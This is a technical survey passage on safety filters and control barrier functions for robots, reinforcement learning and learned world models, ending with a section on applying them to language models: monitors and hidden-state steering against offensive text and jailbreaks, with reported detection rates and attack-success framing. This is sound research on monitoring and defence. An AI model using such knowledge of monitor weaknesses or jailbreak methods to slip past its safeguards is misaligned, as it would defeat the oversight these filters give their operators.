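The ring argument assumes a controller that is continuous and depends only on the robot's state. A switching rule such as "pass on the right if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise on the left" is discontinuous and gets every robot past the disc. Near x₁ = 0, however, small measurement errors can make the controller chatter unless it uses hysteresis. Smaili and Berkane (2024) report in *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* that several hybrid controllers converge from every starting position in this way.

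Meng and Liu instead look for a certificate that may have kinks. They characterise it as the solution of a single partial differential equation and use it to derive a controller whose output may jump. They assume that near the edge of the safe set, there is always an input that both moves the system towards the goal and satisfies the barrier condition.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes a filter that predicts where the nominal controller would take the robot and builds a value function from that prediction. At a stall point, the predicted path enters the obstacle, so the value is negative. The only motion that raises it without moving into the obstacle is along the boundary, so the robot slides off sideways. But where passing on the left and on the right are equally good, the value function has two gradients, and the filter still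 has to choose a side.

**Planning.** A planner with a map can choose which side of an obstacle to pass long before the robot reaches it, and the nominal controller then follows the planned path. The filter is still needed in case the map or the tracking is wrong. Planning is also the natural remedy for flat walls and dents, because a local rule based only on the nearest boundary point provides no basis for moving away from the goal. The drawback is that planning needs information about the environment. Smaili and Berkane note the same drawback in navigation functions, which are artificial landscapes whose only minimum is the goal. In their original form, these functions require complete knowledge of the environment.

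**Modified filters.** Reis and colleagues let their program rotate the control Lyapunov function when the robot comes near a stall point, so that the pull towards the goal no longer directly opposes the barrier. They prove that no stall points remain on the boundary, but not that every trajectory reaches the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that Reis and colleagues only assume the modified program has a solution. Their own modification keeps the original program's safety guarantee without further assumptions and removes every stall point in the interior of the safe set, where a program with a Lyapunov constraint can have them but the plain filter cannot. On the boundary, it removes only one of the types of stall point they distinguish.

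If every stall point is a saddle, the starting states that lead to one form a set of zero area or volume, and a robot with any noise in its motion will eventually drift away from the stall point. Smaili and Berkane prove that their controller brings a velocity-controlled robot to the goal from almost every starting position, provided the obstacles are smooth, far enough apart and sufficiently curved. The robot measures only the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. As it gets closer, the controller removes a growing share of the velocity component towards the obstacle, and removes that component entirely at the safety distance. For a linear planar system with one input and a circular obstacle, Mestres and colleagues find exactly one stall point, which is always a saddle, so a steep enough α also brings the system to the goal from almost every starting state.

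A trap requires more care, because noise does not free the robot and a large share of starting states can lead to it, as with the square. The designer can estimate that share by simulating the filtered system from random states. Before running simulations, the designer can find candidate points with the stall condition, which involves only the boundary and the nominal controller. If the robot heads straight for its goal, the designer can then use the curvature rule to determine which of those points are traps.

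## Training a controller to respect a safe set

A safety filter can be combined with any nominal controller, but the combination performs poorly if the filter often has to replace the controller's inputs. Training can adapt the controller to the specification, with or without a filter. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of constraint in training. Soft constraints only encourage safe behaviour, probabilistic constraints limit the chance of a violation, and hard constraints change unsafe inputs before the system executes them.

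### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the system violates the specification. Suppose the point robot starts at (0, 7), moves at speed 1 and earns a reward R when it reaches the origin. It can drive straight through the disc, which takes 7 units of time, or take the shortest way round, which takes 8.21. Each unit of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.9, and entering the disc costs 10. The straight route enters the disc after one unit of time, so the two returns are

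straight: 0.9⁷R − 0.9 × 10 ≈ 0.478R − 9

round: 0.9^8.21 R ≈ 0.421R.

With R = 100, the straight route returns 38.8 and the detour returns 42.1, so the best controller avoids the disc. With R = 200, the returns are 86.7 and 84.2, so the best controller drives through it. The best route changes at about R = 158. Rare hazards need much larger penalties. If the disc is present in only one episode out of ten and the robot cannot tell in advance, the expected penalty falls to 0.9, and a reward of 16 is enough to make the straight route better.

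When the rewards have a known limit, a large enough penalty outweighs any reward gained by violating the specification. But a learner only approximates the best controller, and it encounters the penalty by violating the specification. Large penalties can also disrupt training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted region, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Without a penalty, the drone violated a constraint in 82.8% of training steps. A penalty of 0.1 reduced this to 67.0%, and a penalty of 1 reduced it to 74.5%. With larger penalties, training did not converge.

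Training a controller with penalties discourages it from entering forbidden states but does not prevent it from doing so.

### A budget for violations

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. The learner maximises the expected return subject to

expected number of violations per episode ≤ d.

In the example with R = 200 and d = 0.1, the best controller drives through the disc in one episode out of ten and goes around it in the others. Raising R increases the incentive to drive through the disc but not the permitted rate of violations, which is the main advantage of this limit over a penalty. However, the controller violates the safe set as often as the limit permits whenever doing so increases its reward.

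A set-based specification requires c(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every time in every episode, with probability 1. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that this corresponds to a budget of exactly zero. Methods that limit the expected cost at each time step, or a measure of the worst outcomes, can still permit individual failures.

Even a budget of zero is hard to enforce by sampling, because the learner has to estimate the violation rate from episodes. A thousand episodes without a violation are compatible with a rate of 0.3%. The limit also applies only to the controller that training is meant to produce, so violations can occur during training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used method of this kind, on the drone task, and it did not converge.

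### What the learner sees when a filter replaces its inputs

With a filter in the training loop, the system executes only inputs that the filter has approved or corrected. The learner usually records the state, the input it proposed, and the next state and reward that the executed input produced, so the filter is effectively part of the environment it learns from.

Filtering can hide information from the learner. In the earlier example of the point robot at (3, 4), with the signed distance and α(s) = s, the filter changes both (−3, −4) and (−2, −4) to (−1, −4), so all three proposals lead to the same state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the best safe input is (0, −4), a learner that proposes (−3, −4) and follows the slope of its value estimate gets no signal to move toward it, because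 the true value is constant as the first component goes from −3 to −1.

A common remedy is to subtract w|u − u_filtered|² from the reward. This penalty is 4w at (−3, −4) and falls to zero at (−1, −4), so the reward again changes with the proposed input. In principle the best return stays the same, because the controller can propose the corrected input itself and get the same result without a penalty. The penalty also gives the learner a training signal before any violation occurs.

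A learner that records only the executed inputs gathers no data on unsafe ones, so its estimates of their values may be badly wrong. The input with the highest estimated value may then be unsafe, and the nearest safe input may not be the best safe one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, found that replacing inputs with the nearest safe ones generally disrupts Q-learning, which chooses inputs by their estimated values, although a simple alternative avoids the problem. For methods that adjust the controller directly along an estimated gradient, they derived corrections that keep the estimate unbiased.

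### Why filtering need not lower the best return

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not cost any performance in the long run. Their main assumption is a perfect filter φ, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest safe set S*:

- whatever the learner proposes, the executed input keeps the next state in S*
- if a proposed input already does this, the filter leaves it unchanged.

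They also assume that every episode starts in S*, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. The best achievable return W under the filter then satisfies

W(x) = max over u of [r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ × expected W(next state)],

where r is the reward and γ < 1 the discount factor. As u runs through all permitted inputs, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as a maximum over safe inputs alone, which gives the equation for the best controller that never fails. The equation has only one solution because its update is a contraction, so the two best returns are equal. It makes no difference which safe input the filter substitutes, since the learner can always propose the best one directly.

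The second condition rules out many practical filters. For instance, the CBF filter with α(s) = 0.25s starts braking the coasting cart from the earlier example at p = 24, although braking from p = 8 would be enough. If a fast approach earns reward, further training cannot recover the reward lost by braking early. The theorem therefore fits a least-restrictive filter better than a smooth one.

The theorem also guarantees convergence only for algorithms that already converge on ordinary problems. Convergence has been proven for Q-learning with a table of values, for example, but not for deep reinforcement learning in general.

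Oh and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task it drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it drove as fast as possible around a circle between walls. They learned a safety value function and a backup controller for each task, then trained the task controller five times with each method, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

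One filter simulated every proposed input followed by up to 100 steps of the backup, and accepted the input only if the car came to rest safely. It had no violations on either task. A second filter relied on the learned value alone and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with CPO or with ordinary training that ended each episode at a violation. On the first task, both filtered controllers matched the return of ordinary training, while CPO needed many more steps to do so. On the circle, the simulating filter produced the highest return, probably because fast driving brings the car close to the walls and the filter prevented many wasted trials.

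The count of zero excludes filter training, which took 2 million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task. The simulating filter also needs an accurate simulator, and its learned backup may reject some safe inputs. So the experiments agree with the theorem but don't meet its assumption of a perfect filter.

### Returns and violations on the drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared training with and without a filter on their simulated drone. The filter planned 20 steps ahead to check that a safe trajectory remained. The filtered runs also started every episode from a state the filter could keep safe and penalised the squared size of each correction. The table shows averages over five training runs per setting, with each run tested from 100 starting states. The highest possible return is 250, and a lower "input change" means smoother control.

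| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input change with filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| Violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
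| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The last column shows the clearest benefit. The remaining 0.22% comes from the filter's slack variables. The best filtered controller's return was less than 2% above that of the best controller trained with a violation penalty, and returns within each setting varied by about 14 points.

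A higher correction weight made the control smoother, but a weight of 100 also lowered the return. With all the modifications and a weight of 1, training passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than plain training, but each step took about five times as long to compute. This tradeoff is more attractive on a real robot, where steps are hard to collect, than in a fast simulator.

Each controller flew a real drone five times, with a highest possible return of 375. The best filtered controller scored 316.1. Controllers trained without a filter scored 311.7 when training included a penalty for violations and 263.5 when it did not.

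### The filter as a layer of the network

A quadratic program can also be the last layer of a neural controller. Training can backpropagate through this layer because the derivatives of its solution with respect to the proposed input and the constraints can be computed. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports better closed-loop performance with such layers than with a separate filter.

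Aliasing also affects the gradient through the layer. At (3, 4), small changes to the proposal (−3, −4) toward the disc do not change the layer's output, so the gradient in that direction is exactly zero. When the filter is part of the environment instead, the learner's imperfect value estimate may still have a useful slope.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the layer and environment versions on four tasks. They proved that both have the same best return, and that the training updates are identical for one class of algorithms with randomised controllers. With deterministic controllers, the layer version did clearly worse on three tasks, and several runs failed to converge. After they added a term that penalises corrections, the best layer version matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

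### Learned class-K rates

*BarrierNet*, by Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), also learns how cautious the layer should be. A network reads an observation z, such as the position of an obstacle, and outputs both a proposed input and a positive rate a(z) that multiplies the class-K function. The constraint becomes

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −a(z)α(h(x)).

Learning the rate, like any other change of α, leaves the safe set unchanged. Training can still adjust the rate where changing the proposal has no effect. For example, at (3, 4) the layer limits the approach speed to a(z). If an expert approaches at speed 2 while a(z) = 1, the imitation error falls as a(z) rises towards 2.

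For constraints of relative degree 2, changing the rate a₁ also changes the set. The high-order construction for the cart uses ψ₁ = v + a₁p. At p = 4 and v = −3, ψ₁ is 1 when a₁ = 1, but it drops to −1 if the network lowers a₁ to 0.5. The exact constraint includes a term for the rate of change of a₁, which Xiao and colleagues set to zero in their navigation examples. Their safety theorem also assumes that the program has a solution, even though they include input limits, so their functions are still what Kim calls candidates.

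*BarrierNet* tested its method on a wheeled robot that had to pass a disc of radius 6 metres, using 100 expert trajectories as training data. A plain network collided with the disc. A filter with fixed rates and the *BarrierNet* controller both avoided it, even when the disc was larger than in training, and the *BarrierNet* controller stayed closer to the expert's path. This comparison measures conservatism relative to the expert, so a cautious expert would produce a cautious controller. In a traffic-merging task, cars trained on an optimal controller that drove exactly at the safety limit dropped slightly below the required gap of 1.8 seconds, because the *BarrierNet* layer acts only at sampling times. When trained on a more cautious controller, all ten models kept the gap.

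*BarrierNet* requires dynamics that are affine in the input. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) removes this restriction by treating the input as part of the state and its rate of change as the new input. The constraint is then linear in the new input.

*Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri, 2025) uses the learned rates in a controller that plans several steps ahead, to make up for the quadratic program's short-sightedness. For each obstacle and planned step, a network outputs the fraction of h that the system may lose. A recurrent version carries information from one step to the next to keep the rates from fluctuating wildly. The planner uses slack variables, so it offers no hard guarantee of safety.

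### Scaling the layer to many robots

Exact gradients through the layer require solving a linear system at every time step of every training trajectory. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, note that earlier methods typically handled at most 16 state variables. They solve the layer's optimization problem by repeating an update that takes little computation until the result stops changing, and differentiate only the last repetition. They prove that the resulting approximate gradient still leads to a stationary point under suitable assumptions.

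The method trained a controller for 100 quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 inputs, using 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. Two methods with exact gradients exceeded the 16 gigabytes available. On smaller problems, the approximation gave worse results. For 50 simple robots, its running cost was 82.3 and its final cost was 0.75, compared with 75.9 and 0.13 for an exact method.

The barrier functions stayed positive along the tested trajectories, but the proof assumes that the constraint matrix has full row rank, which is impossible when there are more constraints than inputs. Upper and lower limits on every input would add two constraints per input, so the theory does not cover robots with limited thrust.

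### Learning when the program has a solution

Learning can also directly address cases where the program has no solution. *Feasibility-Guided Learning for Robust Control in Constrained Optimal Control Problems* (2019) tunes the class-K functions to keep the program solvable, and notes that solvability is hard to express as a reward. In the tutorial *Learning for feasible and safe control with control barrier functions*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2026) learn the parameters of the high-order CBF if solvability depends little on the starting state. If it depends strongly, they use samples to learn a function that separates solvable from unsolvable cases, and enforce it as a constraint with another high-order CBF.

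The training labels for such a function have to record whether the program stays solvable for the rest of the run. Labels that record only whether it is solvable now would give the wrong boundary, as the cart shows. With u_max = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1, the high-order constraint requires u ≥ −2v − p, so the program has a solution whenever 1 + 2v + p ≥ 0. At p = 5 and v = −3 this expression is zero, and only full braking satisfies the constraint. Even under full braking the expression falls at a rate of 1, so a moment later the program has no solution, although the cart could still stop half a unit from the wall.

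### When the trained controller still needs its filter

In the drone experiment, removing the filter after training reduced the return from 214.1 to 31.2 when the correction weight was 1, because the controller had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return. But every controller, however it was trained, violated constraints without the filter, so a good return without the filter is not evidence that the controller is safe without it.

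The theorem of Oh and colleagues also covers only the controller and filter together, and it requires the same filter in training and in operation. In *BarrierNet*, the layer is part of the controller, but the network before it has no guarantee of its own. An engineer would need a separate proof to run a trained controller without its filter, such as a barrier certificate for that controller's closed loop.

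## When the unsafe region is learned from examples

Filtering, verification and training have all started from an explicit margin function, such as the distance to a wall. Some failures have no such formula. Suppose a robot arm has to lift an open bag of candies without spilling any. Whether candies spill depends on the folds of the bag and the position of each candy, and cameras show only part of this. Harmful text is also hard to capture in a formula, because the same words can be a threat in one context and a quotation in another. But in both cases, a person can usually tell whether an example is a failure.

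### From labelled images to a margin function

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) builds a safety filter from human-labelled camera images. An encoder turns the images and the arm's position into a list of numbers z, the latent state. A world model, trained on recordings of the robot, predicts the next latent state from z and the robot's action. People label the recorded images as failures or non-failures, and these labels are used to train a classifier ℓ(z) to be positive on allowed latent states and negative on failures. The classifier serves as the margin function. Reinforcement learning then approximates the safety value function V, which is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it takes the best actions from now on, using the world model's predictions in place of known dynamics.

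Previous latent safety filters of this kind switched to a backup controller at the last moment. LatentCBF instead uses V as a CBF to make smaller, earlier corrections. Nakamura and colleagues found that this fails with the usual training for two reasons, one in the classifier and one in the data.

### Why a classifier gives a flat value function

The usual loss pushes ℓ above a threshold δ on allowed examples and below −δ on failures. (The printed formula has a minimum where it needs a maximum.) The labels don't indicate how close an allowed state is to failure, so the classifier becomes almost a step function, staying near its upper limit on most allowed states and dropping sharply at the boundary.

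In the cart example, replacing the margin p with a step that equals 1 for p ≥ 0 and −1 for p < 0 makes V, the lowest margin ahead, equal to 1 throughout the largest safe set and −1 everywhere else. With u_max = 1 and v = −4, V is 1 both at p = 100 and at p = 8, where the cart has to brake fully. With the original margin, V would be 92 at p = 100 and 0 at p = 8.

The step describes the same safe set as before, but a CBF filter can no longer use V to slow the cart gradually. The discrete-time condition V(next state) ≥ αV(state) now accepts every input that keeps the next state in the safe set, whatever α is. So the CBF filter behaves like a least-restrictive one, and the coasting cart again brakes abruptly at the last moment.

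Nakamura and colleagues also give a bound that links the two functions. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the margin and of the discounted value function, that is, their steepest slopes. Let L_f be the largest factor by which one time step can increase the distance between two states under the same action. If γL_f < 1, where γ is the discount factor, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

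The proof compares V at two states a distance d apart. Taking a minimum or maximum of functions never produces a slope steeper than the steepest of them. The two values therefore differ by at most L_ℓd if V depends only on the present margin, or by at most (1 − γ)L_ℓd + γL_V L_f d if it also depends on future states. Solving the second case for L_V gives the fraction in the bound.

The condition γL_f < 1 is hard to meet. The robot experiment used γ = 0.995, which requires L_f to be below about 1.005, and the cart with a time step of 0.1 already has L_f ≈ 1.05. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in a world model's latent space, and that contact between objects can make the bound weak. When the condition holds, the bound shows that a gentle margin gives a gentle value function. It doesn't prove that a steep margin always gives a steep value function, although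 the cart shows that this can happen.

### The gradient penalty and the mixed data

To get a ramp instead of a step, LatentCBF trains the margin on a sum of three weighted terms:

- the mean of ℓ on failures minus its mean on allowed examples
- the mean of (|∇ℓ(ẑ)| − β)², where each ẑ is a random point on the straight line between an allowed example and a failure
- the sign loss described above, with δ = 0.

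The first term pushes the values of ℓ on the two groups apart. The second penalises any slope other than a small target β, so ℓ has to change gradually between them. Adding a constant to ℓ changes neither term, so the third term is needed to put the zero level at the boundary of the failure set. The first two terms come from Wasserstein GANs, image generators trained against a smooth score that distinguishes real images from generated ones.

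This needs only the original labels. But the slope refers to distance in the latent space, so a margin of 0.2 does not correspond to a fixed number of centimetres or a fixed chance of spilling.

The second problem is that standard training provides almost no data on the actions a CBF filter has to evaluate. The filter uses the function Q(z, a), which estimates the value of V after action a, to evaluate actions close to those of the nominal controller. Reinforcement learning normally trains Q on actions of the safety policy, the controller whose only goal is to avoid failure. In the bag example, this policy may never grasp anything. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half of the training trajectories from the nominal controller and half from the safety policy. In the nominal half, the training target assumes that the nominal controller also chooses the next action, so Q can underestimate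 the value that a recovery after action a would achieve.

At run time, the filter samples thousands of actions and keeps those that satisfy

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε),

where a_safe is the safety policy's action and ε a small allowance for learning errors. It returns the remaining action closest to the nominal one, or a_safe if none remains. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the next latent state for each action instead ran out of memory at 50 actions.

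### A simulated car and an open bag

The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed, chooses its turn rate between −2 and 2, and has to avoid two discs that it sees in an image. Without a filter, 41 of 100 runs had no collisions. The override in the table is the average difference between the filtered and nominal turn rates when the filter intervened.

| Margin function | Largest jump in one step | Override, switching filter | Override, CBF filter | Runs without collision |
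|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 97% |
| With gradient penalty | 0.17 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 100% |

The penalty reduced the largest jump in the margin by 86%. With it, the CBF filter's overrides were 45% smaller than the switching filter's, compared with 13% smaller for the plain classifier. This comparison overstates the penalty's effect because the switching filter's overrides were larger with the penalty than without it. The CBF filter's own overrides were only 15% smaller with the penalty (1.1 versus 1.3), and both figures have standard deviations of about 1.

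The penalty also reduced the share of allowed states that the classifier wrongly rejected, from 2.9% to about 0.7%. But it raised the share of failure states that the classifier accepted as allowed, which is the more dangerous error, from 5% to about 7%.

In the second test, a real robot arm had to lift an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues had deliberately trained the nominal controller on both safe and unsafe grasps. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions with each filter.

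| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, with gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF, plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

None of the filters let the arm spill anything, but two of them avoided spills only by preventing the lift whenever the nominal controller would have spilled. From the position where the nominal controller always chose an unsafe grasp, LatentCBF guided the arm to a safe lift in every trial, while the switching filter did so in 10% of trials. From the position where the nominal grasps varied, LatentCBF succeeded in 40% of trials and the switching filter in 5%. Nakamura and colleagues attribute some of the remaining stalls to corrections that took the arm into situations missing from the nominal controller's training data.

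With no spills in sixty trials, the spill rate from these three positions could still be as high as 4.9%. The mixed data also mattered, since a version trained without nominal trajectories moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials when the arm replayed a fixed unsafe lift. According to the paper, no formal guarantee is possible because the latent states, dynamics and value function are all learned.

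### A learned barrier inside a planner

A classifier's flat regions and steep edges also cause trouble for planners. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, study an arm with seven joints. A network compresses the joint angles and hand position into seven numbers z, and the planner adjusts z by gradient descent until the hand reaches its target. The existing method adds a penalty from a collision classifier to the planner's objective. The penalty's gradient is almost zero far from an obstacle and dominates close to one, so the planner often gets stuck.

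Ravula and Ramesh train a function B that should be at least 1 for collision-free positions and at most −1 for positions in collision. B should also lose at most a fraction α of its value in each planning step. When a proposed step breaks this limit, they correct z along the gradient of B, using the closest-input formula from the safety filter.

With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. With four possible obstacle positions, the success rate was 83.8%. With random obstacles, it fell to 33.0%, while the older classifier-based planner reached 70.5% under matching conditions. The paper attributes the low rate to training on planning steps from a planner that ignores obstacles, because the corrected planner visits different states.

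With random obstacles, the average B before correction was −0.28, so the planner was often already outside the set it was supposed to stay in. Outside the set, the condition requires only a slow return. For α = 0.05, B must rise only from −0.28 to −0.266.

The fixed-obstacle test also shows that B isn't a valid certificate, because 11.8% of the plans made with α = 0, which forbids any decrease in B, still contained a collision. Ravula and Ramesh note that the correction is only accurate for small steps, and that a step that looks safe in the latent space can become an unsafe motion when the network converts it back into joint angles.

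### Information missing from the latent state

A latent safety filter can use only the information its encoder keeps. Suppose the encoder reads one photograph of the cart, which shows its position but not its speed. At p = 4 with u_max = 1, a cart at rest is safe and a cart with v = −4 will hit the wall, but both have the same latent state. If speeds up to 4 are possible, a filter that never accepts a cart that will hit the wall has to reject every cart with p < 8, including those at rest.

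In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantify this loss. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and label each recorded action safe if the backup controller could still recover afterwards and hazardous if it could not. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action. If 120 of 1,000 safe actions lie in such cells, the overlap is 12%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least 12% of the safe actions to reject every recorded hazardous action.

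The overlap depends on cell size. It is 100% when one cell holds all the data and zero when each cell holds only one action, so encoders can only be compared at the same resolution. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared a classifier on top of an ordinary world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, although no encoder can recover information the camera did not record. The filter that used the separate encoder refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

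Conformal prediction sets each filter's threshold using recorded hazards held out from training. A new hazard then passes the filter with probability at most δ. For δ = 5%, this requires at least 19 recorded hazards. The encoder and the score must be fixed before the threshold is set, and the new hazard must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which may not hold for a new planner or a new building. The bound also applies to each hazard separately. At δ = 5%, if errors were independent, a controller that proposed 20 hazards could get at least one past the filter with probability up to 64%.

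Mootz and colleagues also summarise two earlier results on proofs in latent spaces. A barrier for the latent model protects the real system only if it includes a margin proportional to the model's largest prediction error. It also needs a margin for the largest difference in safety between real states that share a latent state. Computing either margin requires access to the true state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have.

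### When the world model is wrong

Even with a complete latent state, errors in the world model carry over to V. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car crossing a slippery area that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The world model underestimated how far the car would move, so V was too high, and the car hit the obstacle with the existing latent filters that were tested.

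One common warning signal is disagreement among several networks trained to predict the same thing. Here it stayed low throughout the slippery area, because networks can agree and still be wrong. The adaptive threshold of Huriot and colleagues reacts to errors in the learned value, but Cao and Bansal point out that this signal can also stay small, since the values are learned from the same wrong model.

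Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the next image. It collects these errors, uses them to set a distance, and takes the lowest V within that distance of the next prediction. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery area, and the filter steered away in time. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds that distance, but not on how often the car crashes. The error also rises only after the dynamics have changed, so the filter can't help if it is already too late to turn when the car reaches the slippery area.

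### Text generation as a trajectory

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each layer of the model computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. As the text grows, these vectors form a trajectory, and researchers can treat harmful output as the failure set. Three methods build on this analogy. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, named after the backward reachable tube. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, for language models that act as agents. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which uses CBFs.

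| | BRT-Align | ReGuard | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | hidden state of the latest token in layer 20 | text of recent observations and actions | hidden state of the latest token in layer 20 |
| Input | a vector added to the hidden state | the agent's next action, written as tokens | the change in the hidden state between tokens |
| Labels | score of an offensive-language classifier | simulated outcomes, such as distance to an obstacle | a classifier's verdict on the whole response, copied to every token |
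| Learned function | lowest margin ahead without intervention | lowest margin ahead under the best actions | boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states |
| Baselines | SaP, RE-Control | prompted models, short-sighted guardrails, LlamaGuard | safety prompts, fine-tuning, fixed steering directions, SaP |

SaP encloses safe hidden states in a polytope and uses optimisation to move states outside it back inside. RE-Control learns a value function for hidden states and follows its gradient. LlamaGuard classifies actions as safe or unsafe but offers no alternative to an unsafe one.

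Unlike the other two methods, ReGuard deals with failures that have formulas, at least inside the simulator. In a shopping task, for example, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. ReGuard has to learn how the text an agent reads and writes relates to that margin.

### Predicting and steering offensive text

BRT-Align's margin is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. A network learns V for the language model without steering, so a negative value predicts offensive text but does not mean that steering would fail. When V drops to a threshold, the method samples vectors from a ball of radius R and adds the one that gives the highest V.

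On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the version of the monitor trained with the safety recursion correctly classified 98.5% of offensive responses and 75.0% of inoffensive ones. SaP flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing. Across five models, the new monitor raised its first correct warning after 7 to 12 tokens on average. The discount factor limits how far ahead the monitor can detect an offensive token. With γ = 0.99 and a margin that drops from 0.5 to −0.5 at the first offensive token, V stays positive as long as that token is at least 69 tokens away.

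Among prompts that led to offensive responses without steering, BRT-Align made 54% to 85% of the responses inoffensive, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 40% for SaP and 17% to 48% for RE-Control. Most responses were already inoffensive without steering, so the effect across all prompts was smaller. The share of inoffensive responses rose from 92.0% to 96.8% for Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 98.1% to 98.3% for gpt-oss-20b.

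Karnik and Bansal describe the steering as minimal, but the rule maximizes V rather than minimizing the change. For Qwen2 they chose R = 100, although the longest hidden state had a length of only 80, so the added vector could be longer than the state. They chose settings such as R on one of the three data sets used for the final comparison. They list reduced coherence in some models and the restriction to offensive language as limitations.

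### Agents that must act

Refusing to answer can prevent offensive text, but it doesn't help an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a monitor and a recovery policy together. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to drive a simulated car from a text description of its surroundings.

| Driving policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
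| Policy that reads the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-5 was the best of five models that they prompted without fine-tuning. The comparison dates from 2025, so newer models might do better.

ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. Its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which recovery failed. When ReGuard was used as a filter for three other driving agents, it gave the highest success rate with each. LlamaGuard had fewer failures, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger.

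In the shopping task, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout and had to get the total below 50 dollars. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained 1-billion-parameter model succeeded from five. In a third task, ReGuard advised a driver played by another language model and raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. The prompt for this task already contained the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to decide when to speak and how to persuade the driver.

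### Barriers against jailbreaks

BarrierSteer targets jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. It trains four barrier networks to be nonnegative on safe hidden states, with at least one negative on each unsafe state, and combines their outputs with the smooth minimum. If the result b is negative at a new token, the method solves the CBF quadratic program, which has a closed-form solution, and replaces the hidden state.

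When b is nearly linear over the step, the formula moves the hidden state until b is at least its value at the previous token plus α times the size of the current violation. Suppose α = 0.01 and b falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The correction raises it to about 0.505, which is safe. If b was already −0.5 and falls to −0.6, the correction raises it only to −0.494. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not reach the safe set.

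The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The known attacks are nine methods that also supplied training data, tested on harmful requests that were not in that data. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model and was not used in training.

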